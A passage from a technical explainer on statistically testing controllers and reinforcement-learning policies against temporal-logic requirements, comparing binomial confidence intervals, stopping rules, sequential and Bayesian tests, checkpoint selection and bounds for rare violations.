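B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The lower end of the interval is 0 if no run passes, and the upper end is 1 if every run passes. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 948, 53) and BETA.INV(0.975, 949, 52) give the lower and upper ends of the interval for the thermostat.

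### 948 passes in 1,000 runs

Here are the four 95% intervals for the two tests from the start of this section:

| Method | 948 of 1,000 | Width | 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.934 to 0.962 | 0.028 | 0.854 to 1.046 |
| Wilson | 0.932 to 0.960 | 0.028 | 0.764 to 0.991 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.932 to 0.961 | 0.029 | 0.751 to 0.999 |
| Okamoto | 0.905 to 0.991 | 0.086 | 0.646 to 1 |

All four intervals for the thermostat contain the true value of 0.9476. With 1,000 runs, the first three barely differ, but the Okamoto interval is three times as wide. The difference is more striking for the failure probability, where the Clopper–Pearson interval is 3.9% to 6.8% and the Okamoto interval is 0.9% to 9.5%.

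The choice of interval matters more with 20 runs. The Wald interval for the throttle controller's probability of passing has a lower limit of 0.85, but the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both include 0.77. The policy without the shield passed 12 of its 20 runs, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.36 to 0.81.

### Calculating the coverage

A single test can't show whether a method is sound, but the method's coverage for a given p and n is easy to calculate. Budde and colleagues compute the interval for each possible number of passes from 0 to n, then add up the probabilities of the numbers whose intervals contain p.

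For 20 runs of the thermostat with p = 0.9476, the Wald interval contains p if 16, 17, 18 or 19 runs pass. These results have probabilities 0.015, 0.066, 0.198 and 0.377, so the coverage is 0.66. It is this low mainly because all 20 runs pass with probability 0.34, and the interval is then the single point 1. Nearly all of the errors therefore overstate the probability of passing, which is the worse direction for a safety claim.

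The same calculation for other methods and numbers of runs gives:

| Runs | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Okamoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |

A common rule of thumb allows the Wald interval when the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least five. A hundred runs of the thermostat meet this condition, with 5.2 expected failures, but the interval's coverage is only 0.89. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes the coverage as "chaotic" and concludes that the usual textbook conditions for using the interval can't be trusted.

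Other comparisons also found that Wald intervals have lower coverage than Wilson intervals. For 20 trials and a confidence level of 95%, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports an average coverage of 85.1% for Wald and 95.3% for Wilson, with Wald's coverage falling close to 0 at extreme values of p. For 100 trials, *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) found that Wald's coverage was far too low over almost the whole range of p. Wald's longest intervals were also longer than Wilson's, so accepting its lower coverage does not guarantee a shorter interval.

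Budde and colleagues calculated coverage for 50 runs at 90% confidence. The coverage of the Wald and plain Wilson intervals fell below 0.9 for some values of p. Okamoto's coverage was above 0.98 for all values of p, so the method used far more runs than 90% confidence requires.

### How many runs to plan

Suppose the tester wants an interval of the form p̂ ± ε and has to fix n beforehand. Solving the Okamoto formula for n gives

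n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs. Because ε is squared, halving it takes four times as many.

Clopper–Pearson has no such formula because the interval's width depends on how many runs pass. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the interval is widest when exactly half the runs pass, so a program can search for the smallest n at which this widest interval is narrow enough. For ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues give 9,701 runs, just over half of Okamoto's number.

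For small ε, the Okamoto bound needs about 2 ln(2/δ)/z² times as many runs in the worst case as methods based on the normal distribution, and Clopper–Pearson needs nearly the same number as those methods. The factor falls as the confidence level rises, from 1.92 at 95% to 1.40 at 99.9%.

A good controller is unlikely to fail half its runs, so choosing n for that worst case is usually far too cautious. If about 95% of runs pass, as with the thermostat, the Clopper–Pearson interval reaches a half-width of 0.01 after about 2,000 runs. The tester can therefore choose a fixed n from a rough guess of p. The guess affects only the interval's width, since Clopper–Pearson is sound for any n chosen in advance. The interval is not sound if the tester checks it after each run and stops once it is narrow enough.

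### What the tools do by default

In their survey of statistical model checkers, Budde and colleagues took the default methods from the papers describing the tools and, for some tools, also checked the documentation or a current version. Eight tools could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs:

| Default method | Tools | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | COSMOS, UPPAAL SMC | yes |
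| Okamoto | C-SMC, Plasma Lab, earlier versions of MODES | yes |
| Wilson, uncorrected | FIG | no |
| Normal or Student's t interval | SBIP, PRISM | no |

Student's t interval is a normal interval with a slightly larger multiplier for small samples. So five of the eight tools used a sound method, but three of them used the wasteful one. Ten tools could keep simulating until they reached a target precision, but only Plasma Lab and SBIP did so soundly, both with the Okamoto bound.

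The researchers then made Clopper–Pearson the default in MODES. Their survey covers versions from 2024 or earlier, so other defaults may have changed too. An unsound default does little harm when the number of runs is fixed and the tool reports how many passed, because the tester can compute the Clopper–Pearson interval from these two numbers.

### The case for approximate intervals

Many statisticians prefer the approximate methods. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) calls the Clopper–Pearson interval "unnecessarily conservative" and proposes adjusting it so that its average coverage is close to the confidence level. Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommended the Wilson interval, or an interval based on a standard prior, for small samples. Wang, Zarei and colleagues chose Clopper–Pearson for the statistical model checking algorithms in *Statistical Verification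 of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), but noted that Wilson and similar methods would need fewer runs, although they are correct only in the limit of many runs.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives two reasons for judging a method by its average coverage. The first is that many statisticians today think of the confidence level as an average. The second is that when the model describes the real process imperfectly, even a guaranteed minimum coverage is only approximate. The second reason applies to every simulated controller, because no simulator matches the real room exactly.

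The paper also gives the classical reply, that having more confidence than stated is a less serious mistake than having less. This reply is strong for a controller, because the average is taken over all values of p from 0 to 1, while the tester has one controller, usually with p close to 1, where the approximate methods are least reliable. An imperfect simulator doesn't justify a weaker interval either, because the simulator's error and the statistical error add up, and allowing more of the second doesn't reduce the first.

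Using a sound interval also adds little simulation time. To guarantee a half-width of 0.01 for any p, the Wilson interval needs 9,600 runs and the Clopper–Pearson interval needs 9,701, about 1% more. Approximate intervals are easier to justify when each run is an expensive physical test. For 19 passes in 20 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 9% wider than Wilson's, and running enough extra tests to remove that difference could be costly. Even then, the Wald interval's only advantage is its short formula.

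### Averages of real-valued outcomes

A tester may also want to know the average margin, the average energy use or the average number of steps that a run spends outside the band. The usual interval for the mean of n outcomes X₁ to Xₙ is the normal interval,

X̄ ± z · σ̂/√n,

where X̄ is their average and σ̂ their standard deviation. It can fail badly when rare runs have extreme outcomes. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a high reward occurs with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and the true mean is 1. In repeated tests of 500 runs, 95% intervals contained the true mean only about 39% of the time.

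For example, if the reward is 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 on average and 0 in all others, a test of 500 runs has probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, of containing no high reward. In that case every outcome is 0, so σ̂ is also 0 and the interval is the single point 0, and nothing in the runs indicates that a high reward is possible.

This example was built to make the method fail. To test the normal interval on ordinary models, the researchers repeated a 1,000-run test 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark problems. Coverage averaged 0.946, and the lowest was 0.908. On 10 of the 44 problems, coverage was statistically significantly below 0.95, when about one such result would be expected by chance. The normal interval's coverage is therefore slightly too low on typical models and occasionally far too low, and a tester who sees only the runs may be unable to tell which kind of model it is.

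A sound interval requires limits a and b that no outcome can exceed. Without an upper limit, an outcome too rare to appear in the test could be large enough to raise the mean by any amount. With a finite horizon, limits are usually easy to find. A total reward over steps 0 to T, for example, is at most T + 1 times the highest reward for a single step. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the interval

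X̄ ± (b − a) · √(ln(2/δ)/2n),

which for pass-or-fail scores, with a = 0 and b = 1, is the Okamoto interval.

The interval can be very wide. In a 50-step run that starts at the centre, the thermostat spends an average of 1.32 steps outside the band, but a single run can spend up to 49. With 1,000 runs the half-width is 49 × 0.043, or about 2.1 steps, so the tester can conclude little more than that the average is below 3.4. Reducing the half-width to 0.1 steps would take about 443,000 runs. For safety, the tester would learn more from the pass rate, which 1,000 runs determine to within about 0.014.

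### A band around the whole distribution

Instead of an average, the tester can estimate the whole distribution of the margin. Let F(x) be the probability that a random run has a margin of x or less, and let F̂(x) be the share of the n test runs with a margin of x or less. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, DKW for short, guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

F̂(x) − Δ ≤ F(x) ≤ F̂(x) + Δ for every x at once, where Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/2n).

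For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, Δ is 0.043. This equals the half-width of the Okamoto interval, but here the 95% confidence applies to all thresholds simultaneously.

For the thermostat's always property, one set of runs therefore covers every narrower or wider temperature range with the same centre. For example, a run has an always margin of at least 0.3 exactly when the room stays between 19.3 and 21.7 degrees throughout. The DKW band gives sound intervals for the probability of staying within each of these ranges, so the tester can choose a range after looking at the results. A Clopper–Pearson interval is much narrower but covers only one range, which the tester has to choose beforehand. The recorded margins have to come from runs that continued to the horizon.

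*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive other quantities, such as quantiles, from the DKW band. The 10% quantile of the margin is the value that 10% of runs stay at or below. To bound it, the tester sorts the 1,000 margins from lowest to highest. With Δ = 4.3%, the range runs from 5.7% to 14.3%, so the true quantile lies between the 58th and the 143rd margin. The 1% quantile has no useful lower limit with 1,000 runs, because Δ is larger than 1%.

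The conditional value-at-risk, or tail average, at 10% is the average margin of the worst 10% of runs. With 1,000 runs, the tester calculates its upper limit by dropping the lowest 4.3% of the sorted margins and averaging the next 10%. For the lower limit, the tester assumes that 4.3% of all runs have the lowest possible margin, which must be known, and fills the remaining 5.7% with the lowest margins from the test. This assumed worst case makes up 43% of the weight in the lower limit. With 10,000 runs, it would make up about 14%.

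One of the paper's test cases is a model with 17 billion states in which a collector draws coupons until the set is complete. After 100 runs, the 95% interval for the average number of draws was 10.08 to infinity, because a run has no maximum length. But the interval for the 30% quantile was 9 to 11, and the interval for the average of the lowest 30% was 4.56 to 10.14. After 1,000 runs, these two intervals narrowed to 10 to 11 and 7.28 to 9.21. For each number of runs, all the intervals come from the same DKW band, so they all hold at once with 95% confidence, and the tester doesn't have to divide the allowed error among them.

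More runs don't always narrow the interval for a quantile. If an outcome is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the median by the usual definition is 1, but no sound method can rule out 2, however many runs it uses, because the true probability of getting 1 might be slightly below one half, which would make the median 2. A quantile of the margin can jump in the same way when a controller either stays well inside the band or fails completely.

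The DKW band also gives an interval for the mean. Its lower limit is the sample mean after moving the highest share Δ of the outcomes to a, and its upper limit is the sample mean after moving the lowest share Δ to b. This interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. On the 44 benchmark problems, with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide. Most of the gain was at the lower end, because few outcomes came near the loose upper bound b. The upper end matters more for a quantity that should be small, such as the time a system spends outside the band, and there the two methods often give nearly the same result.

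### A bound on the margin of the next run

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee, for the outcome of one new run. The tester sorts the margins of n test runs from lowest to highest, chooses δ beforehand, and calculates

j = (n + 1) · δ, rounded down.

The new run's margin is then at least the j-th lowest margin with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, j is 50.

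The proof assumes only that all the runs are independent and come from the same policy and simulator. The new run is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order, so it is among the lowest j with probability j/(n + 1), which is at most δ. This holds for any distribution of the margins and any size of neural network.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that a useful bound requires at least (1 − δ)/δ runs. For δ = 0.05 this is only 19 runs, and the bound is then the lowest margin among them. A bound on the margin of whole runs applies to the property itself, whereas the throttle controller's shield used conformal prediction to bound errors in airspeed predictions.

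Nineteen runs are enough for a 95% conformal guarantee, even though the Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 runs is very wide, because the conformal probability is an average over the randomness in both the test runs and the new run. It describes how often the new run meets the bound if someone repeatedly does a new test, computes a new bound and compares it with one new run. A tester normally does one test and then relies on the same bound for every later run. With that bound fixed, the probability that a later run meets it may be higher or lower than 95%.

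Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the probability that a later run meets the bound. If the margins are continuously distributed, it is a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − j and j. With δ = 0.05 and 19 runs, the probability is below 0.9 in about one in seven tests (0.9¹⁹). With 1,000 runs, it is nearly always between 0.93 and 0.97.

They also checked the average guarantee in a simulated robot task with noisy sensors. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times each with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration runs, using δ = 0.05. The bound held for the new case in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of repetitions, respectively. The standard error is about one percentage point, so these figures are consistent with the guarantee of at least 95%.

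A tester who wants a guarantee about later runs as a whole can use a lower margin as the bound. The survey uses Hoeffding's inequality to choose this margin, allowing a probability β that an unlucky test makes the guarantee false. With 1,000 runs and both δ and β equal to 0.05, the bound drops from the 50th-lowest margin to the 11th-lowest. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of later runs will meet the bound. An exact calculation with the beta distribution allows the 39th-lowest margin, for the same reason that the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower than Okamoto's.

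In the thermostat's test, 52 of 1,000 runs failed. The 50th-lowest margin is therefore below 0, so the conformal bound at δ = 0.05 doesn't show that a new run satisfies the always property. At δ = 0.06 the bound is the 60th-lowest margin, which is not negative, so the tester could conclude that a new run satisfies the property with probability at least 0.94. This figure is higher than the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, 0.932, because the conformal guarantee doesn't account for the chance that these 1,000 runs had unusually few failures.

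The conformal guarantee no longer holds if the tester chooses δ after seeing the margins. A tester who picks the smallest δ for which the bound isn't negative would claim a satisfaction probability of 948/1,001, or 0.947. This claimed probability is almost equal to the pass rate, and it is higher than the true probability in nearly half of all tests. The tester should use the Clopper–Pearson interval for claims about how often the controller satisfies the property. The conformal bound is more useful when the size of the margin matters, such as when deciding how much tolerance to leave between the controller's band and a limit that would damage equipment.

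## Stopping rules, threshold tests and repeated use of test runs

A Clopper–Pearson interval is sound if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance and uses those runs to test only one controller. Many testers instead stop when the answer looks clear and test several versions of a controller before choosing one, and the interval formula doesn't account for either practice.

### Checking the interval after every run

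Suppose a tester wants a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval no wider than 0.1, computes it after every run, and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. If no run fails, the test stops after 36 runs with an interval from 0.903 to 1. If one of the first 36 runs fails and the next 18 pass, it stops after 54 runs with an interval from 0.901 to almost 1. For a controller with p = 0.9, both intervals lie entirely above the true value.

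With a fixed number of runs, either mistake would have a probability below the 0.025 that the method allows for intervals that are too high. The probability of no failures in 36 runs is 0.0225, and the probability of at most one failure in 54 runs is 0.0237. But a tester who checks after every run could make the mistake at either point. The probability of stopping wrongly is 0.0225 at run 36 and 0.0135 at run 54, for a total of 0.036, which is above the 0.025 limit.

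The interval is narrower when the observed pass rate is close to 1, so the test tends to stop when that rate happens to be too high. Budde and colleagues calculated that, for a half-width of 0.05 and 90% confidence, the coverage of this "sequential Clopper–Pearson" method falls below 0.9 for some values of p. UPPAAL SMC uses the method by default when the user asks for a given precision.

The Chow–Robbins method does the same with the Wald interval. Chow and Robbins proved that the interval's coverage approaches the stated level as the target width shrinks towards 0, but their proof doesn't guarantee the coverage at any particular width. If the first run passes, the Wald interval has width 0, so a program that followed the rule literally would stop after that run. Setting a minimum number of runs helps only partly. With a minimum of 50, the thermostat has a 0.07 probability of passing all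 50 runs, in which case the tester reports a satisfaction probability of exactly 1.

Stopping when the interval lies above some desired value is even riskier, because with no limit on the number of runs, an ordinary 95% interval will exclude the true p at some point with probability 1.

### Stopping rules that keep the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to calculate the number of runs for the worst case and not look at the interval until all the runs are finished. For a half-width of 0.01, this takes 9,701 runs, as shown in the previous section.

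A two-stage design usually needs far fewer runs. Budde and colleagues suggest using part of the allowed error on a rough first estimate. For example, the tester might run the thermostat 500 times and see 474 passes, which gives a 99% interval that starts at about 0.917. This interval uses 1 percentage point of the allowed 5% error, leaving 4 for the final interval. A controller with p = 0.917 needs about 3,300 further runs for a 96% interval with a half-width of 0.01, and a better controller needs fewer. The tester computes the final interval from these 3,300 runs alone. The total is 3,800 runs instead of 9,701.

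Frey's alternative is to check after every run, but at a stricter confidence level chosen so that the whole procedure has the right coverage. According to Budde and colleagues, finding this level becomes very hard for tests of only 100 to 1,000 runs.

A confidence sequence lets the tester stop at any time and for any reason. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain p at once with probability at least 1 − δ. One simple construction keeps every value of p for which

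(n + 1) · P(exactly s passes in n runs, given p) > δ.

The proof uses the quantity M = 1 / [(n + 1) · P(exactly s passes in n runs, given p)]. For each pass probability q between 0 and 1, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the results under q divided by their probability under p, and M is the average of these ratios. M starts at 1 and is always positive, and if p is the true value, the expected value of M after the next run equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The true p therefore stays in all the intervals with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the test goes on.

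For 948 passes in 1,000 runs, this 95% interval is 0.917 to 0.970, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.932 to 0.961. Being able to stop at any time makes the interval nearly twice as wide. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in the 1960s, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies it to decision processes.

### Testing whether p is at least θ

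Often the tester only needs to know whether p reaches a required value θ, not the value of p itself. The tester can decide this with fewer runs by using Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons used in their 2002 method.

The tester chooses a value on each side of θ. With θ = 0.93 for the thermostat, these could be p₀ = 0.94 and p₁ = 0.92. The test should accept a controller with p ≥ p₀ and reject one with p ≤ p₁. Let α be the allowed probability of wrongly rejecting a controller and β the allowed probability of wrongly accepting one. After s passes and v failures, the likelihood ratio is

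Λ = (p₁/p₀)ˢ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ᵛ.

A high Λ means the results are more probable under p₁ than under p₀. The tester rejects the controller once Λ is at least (1 − β)/α, accepts it once Λ is at most β/(1 − α), and otherwise does another run.

With α = β = 0.05, the limits are 19 and 1/19. The arithmetic is easier in logarithms. Each pass lowers ln Λ by 0.0215, each failure raises it by 0.288, and the test stops at −2.94 or +2.94. A thermostat that never fails is therefore accepted after 137 runs, and every failure adds about 13.4 to the number of passes it needs. Wald's approximations give these results for different controllers:

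| True p | Probability of acceptance | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9476 (the thermostat) | 0.996 | 550 |
| 0.94 | 0.95 | 900 |
| 0.93 | 0.47 | 1,400 |
| 0.92 | 0.05 | 820 |

A fixed-size test with the same error limits would need about 1,750 runs. The sequential test needs the fewest runs when the controller is clearly good or clearly bad, but a single test of a borderline controller can need many more than 1,750.

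The range from 0.92 to 0.94 is the indifference region, in which the test may give either answer. A controller with p = 0.925 doesn't meet the requirement but has an 18% chance of acceptance. If 0.93 is a strict minimum, the tester should set p₁ = 0.93 and p₀ = 0.95. The thermostat then falls just inside the indifference region, so the test takes about 920 runs on average and wrongly rejects it about 10% of the time.

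Wald's limits are approximate, and one of the two error probabilities can be as high as 0.053. Using 20 and 1/20 as the limits keeps both at or below 0.05. The test also gives only a verdict. A Clopper–Pearson interval computed from the passes and failures at the stopping point is unsound, because the results determined the number of runs.

Any sound interval can also serve as a threshold test. The answer is "yes" if the whole interval is above θ, "no" if it is below, and "unknown" otherwise. The thermostat's interval of 0.932 to 0.961 gives a "yes" for θ = 0.93. With 1,000 runs, about 62% of tests end in "yes" and nearly all the others in "unknown". Adding 500 runs after an "unknown" and computing the interval again would be another case of optional stopping, unless the tester had planned the second attempt and divided the allowed error between the two.

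### Bayesian checking

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior for p, usually a beta distribution, because updating it takes only addition. With prior Beta(a, b), the distribution after s passes and v failures, called the posterior, is

Beta(a + s, b + v).

The prior with a = b = 1 treats all values of p as equally likely. After 948 passes and 52 failures, the posterior is Beta(949, 53), and the probability that p is at least 0.93 is the share of this distribution above 0.93. In a spreadsheet, 1 − BETA.DIST(0.93, 949, 53, TRUE) gives about 0.988.

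This 0.988 is a probability that this particular controller meets the requirement, whereas a confidence level describes the method over repeated tests. But the probability depends on the prior. Suppose 97 of 100 runs pass. With the uniform prior, the probability that p ≥ 0.93 is 0.93. If a tester instead believes that one in ten controllers from this training method has p = 0.95 and the rest have p = 0.92, the same runs give a probability of only 0.38.

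Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, used the posterior during training. Their requirement has two parts, for example that an always property holds with probability at least 0.85, and that the learner is 98% confident of this. At each training step, the program creates 20 slightly altered copies of the policy, runs each once, and adds the passes and failures to a running count. If c is the posterior probability that the requirement holds, the return gets the weight

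λ = max(0, c − 0.98) / 0.02,

and avoiding violations gets the weight 1 − λ. Training therefore works only on safety until the confidence reaches 98%, and then gradually takes the return into account.

In one experiment, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible, but could come within 0.1 of it no more than a set number of times (one or four) in 50 steps. Over five training sessions of 60,000 runs each, the share of runs that met the limit stayed just above the required 0.85. A variant that used the plain pass rate instead of the posterior was more cautious than necessary and earned a lower return. In a second experiment, on a small grid with a moving obstacle, the agent easily exceeded the required 0.9 because the quickest route to the target was also the safest.

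The running count mixes results from many policies, so its posterior doesn't apply to the final one. Belzner and Wirsing acknowledge this. Every 1,000 training runs, they froze the policy and tested it with up to 1,000 new runs. Even late in training, some policies for the particle task could violate the requirement.

Their separate test stops as soon as the posterior probability that the requirement holds rises to 0.98 or falls to 0.02. They describe the 98% as a limit on the rates of false positives and false negatives, but it holds only as an average over policies whose true p follows the prior, not for each policy. With a required probability of 0.85, for example, the program rejects a policy as soon as it fails twice within its first three runs. A policy with p = 0.9 meets the requirement, but the probability that it is rejected within three runs is 0.028, which already exceeds 2%.

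Bayesian methods are still used in training. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for instance, applies Bayesian learning to uncertainty about the environment. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 for testing finished policies need no prior and limit the error for every possible controller.

### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Training programs usually save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Suppose a designer tests 20 checkpoints on 100 runs each and keeps the best, and suppose that all 20 really have p = 0.95. A given checkpoint passes 99 or more runs with probability 0.037, so the probability that at least one of them does is

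1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰ ≈ 0.53.

On average, the highest-scoring of the 20 checkpoints passes about 98.6 of its 100 runs, although all 20 are equally good. With probability 0.11, at least one checkpoint passes all 100 runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval for such a checkpoint starts at 0.964, above its true probability of passing a run.

The best remedy is to choose the checkpoint with these runs and then test it on new ones. The choice can't bias the new runs, so the ordinary interval is sound. Each set of new runs works for only one test, so a designer who goes back to training after a disappointing result needs new seeds for the next test.

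If new runs are impractical, the designer can correct for the number of tests. By the union bound, giving each of the 20 intervals an error probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 is enough for all of them, including the chosen checkpoint's, to contain their true pass probabilities with 95% confidence. For 99 passes in 100 runs, this lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.946 to 0.914. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the same division of the error for programs that estimate every transition probability of a model. The correction works even if all the checkpoints faced the same disturbances.

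With many runs per checkpoint, correcting for 20 tests makes each interval about 1.5 times as wide, and restoring the original width takes about 2.4 times as many runs. Testing only the chosen checkpoint again usually takes fewer runs. Dividing the allowed error equally can also use more runs than necessary when some comparisons are much easier than others. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking several policies, shifts the allowed error between comparisons as results come in.

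### Comparing two policies

Running two policies on the same seeds can make a comparison much more precise. Suppose an old policy passes 950 of 1,000 runs and a new one passes 965. If the sets of runs were independent, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time.

Now suppose that each run of the old policy had the same draughts and sensor noise as the matching run of the new one. In 30 of the pairs both policies failed, in 20 only the old one failed, and in 5 only the new one failed. Pairs in which both policies had the same result don't show which is better. If the policies were equally good, each of the other 25 pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would have a probability of only 0.4%. Pairing removed most of the luck from the comparison, because the 30 hardest runs were hard for both policies.

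Optional stopping can also make comparisons between policies unreliable. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated repeating a standard fixed-size test after every trial, and found that it declared a winner between equally good policies more often than its error limit allowed. Their own method, STEP, requires the tester to set a maximum number of trials. It divides the allowed error evenly among those trials and calculates beforehand which combinations of pass counts justify stopping.

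STEP was tested mostly on robots trained to imitate people, where every trial takes human effort, but it works for any policy with pass-or-fail results. In one towel-folding task, the earlier of two checkpoints from the same training session succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and the later one in 92% of 50. The sequential methods tested would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials per policy. In a simulated comparison over several tasks, STEP needed 392 trials and the next-best practical method needed 554. The largest saving over earlier sequential methods was 32%.

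Small differences still took many trials to detect. Two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68 and 76 of 100 trials, and no method reached a decision. Even a fixed-size test would need nearly 500 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential comparison to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that a robot completed. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence X that starts at 1. If the old policy scores r₀ in a trial and the new one scores r₁, then X is multiplied by

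1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, X isn't expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality it reaches 20 with probability at most 0.05. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. With pass-or-fail scores and ξ fixed at 0.5, a trial that only the new policy passes multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such trials in a row are enough. The argument depends only on the average difference, so the two policies may face the same disturbances.

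On five simulated manipulation tasks, a fixed plan would have used 2,000 runs. STEP needed 1,280 with pass-or-fail results, and N-SCORE needed 598 with partial credit for completed subtasks, 70% fewer than the fixed plan. On five tasks with real robots, the fixed plan would have used 500 trials, while STEP needed 376 and N-SCORE needed 286. An older general-purpose method needed only 260, so the reduction on real robots came from the more detailed scores rather than from N-SCORE itself.

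They also compared policies from standard reinforcement learning algorithms by their returns. Comparing PPO and DDPG over seven simulated tasks took 894 runs with N-SCORE and 1,758 with the older method, instead of 14,000. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods came from one task, balancing a pendulum.

These savings are of limited use for a temporal-logic requirement, because a policy with a higher average return or more partial credit can be less likely to satisfy the formula, as the section on rewards showed. A tester who wants to know which policy stays in the band more often has to compare pass-or-fail results. For those comparisons, the sequential methods saved 25% to 36% of the simulated runs.

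The paper's main theorem also confuses an error rate with a posterior probability. It states that, after the test declares the new policy better, the probability that it isn't better is at most α. The proof instead bounds the probability that the test declares the new policy better when it isn't. Suppose that one new policy in ten is a real improvement, the test detects 90% of real improvements, and α is 0.05. Out of 1,000 new policies, the test correctly declares 90 better and wrongly declares 45 better, so a third of its declarations are false.

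### Controllers tuned on the tested scenarios

A designer may tune a controller until it passes every scenario in a set, where a scenario is one random sequence of disturbances. A 100% pass rate on that set is then expected. But if few of the scenarios influenced the final controller, the others still provide some evidence about how it will perform on new ones. The scenario approach uses this to bound the probability that the controller fails a new scenario.

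*Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a cruise controller that sets a car's driving force from its speed and its distance to the car in front. The controller is a simple formula with three adjustable numbers and was not learned by reinforcement learning. The car had to reach one small range of distances and speeds after three steps and another after four. An optimiser searched for the numbers that would let the car tolerate the largest disturbances while satisfying this requirement in every sampled scenario.

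A scenario counts towards the "complexity" of the solution if removing it would change the solution. With M scenarios, complexity k and confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new scenario violates the requirement is at most 1 − t, where t solves

(β/M) · Σ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(M, k) tᴹ⁻ᵏ.

The sum runs over m from k to M − 1, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With 500 scenarios, the complexity was 9, and the violation probability was at most 0.046 with 99% confidence. The bound applies to disturbances drawn from the same distribution, up to the size the optimiser found.

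Had the designer instead tested a finished controller on 500 fresh runs without a failure, the 99% upper limit would be 1 − 0.01^(1/500), or about 0.009. The table compares the two for the three sample sizes in the paper:

| Scenarios | Complexity | Bound for the tuned controller | Bound from as many fresh runs, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.851 | 0.369 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.202 | 0.045 |
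| 500 | 9 | 0.046 | 0.009 |

With 500 scenarios, reusing them makes the bound about five times as high. When there has been no tuning, the scenario approach has no advantage to offset the higher bound. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that a scenario-based interval others had proposed for estimating a single probability is a weaker version of the Clopper–Pearson interval.

For a neural network, finding the complexity directly would mean retraining once for each scenario, with that scenario left out. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) avoids this by giving the training algorithm a small, selected part of the data, a few scenarios at a time. It derives the guarantee from results on sample compression, and it works with any algorithm that learns from data. *Pick-to-Learn Calibration of an MPC Policy for an Origin-to-Destination Flight Problem* (2026) uses the method to calibrate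 a flight controller that plans ahead with a model.

These methods are most useful when scenarios are scarce, such as recorded flights or days of weather data, because every scenario can contribute to the design. With a simulator, a designer could tune on 250 scenarios and test on 250 new ones. With no failures among the new ones, the bound would be 0.018 at 99% confidence, and with up to four failures it would be at most 0.046.

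## Violations too rare for plain simulation

A controller that fails once in 100,000 runs will usually pass every run of an ordinary test. Let q be its violation probability, which is 1 minus the satisfaction probability. All n runs of a test pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and a tester can rule out any q for which this is below 0.05. With 95% confidence, a test without failures therefore shows that q is at most

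1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

It takes about 3,000 runs without a violation to show that q is below 0.001, and about 3 million to show that it is below 0.000001. These figures come from the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, which is valid if the tester fixes n in advance. One violation raises the upper bound on q from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

A controller has to be much better than the requirement to pass such a test reliably. If q is 0.0005, half the allowed 0.001, the controller gets through 3,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, q has to be at most about 0.000035.

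### The relative error

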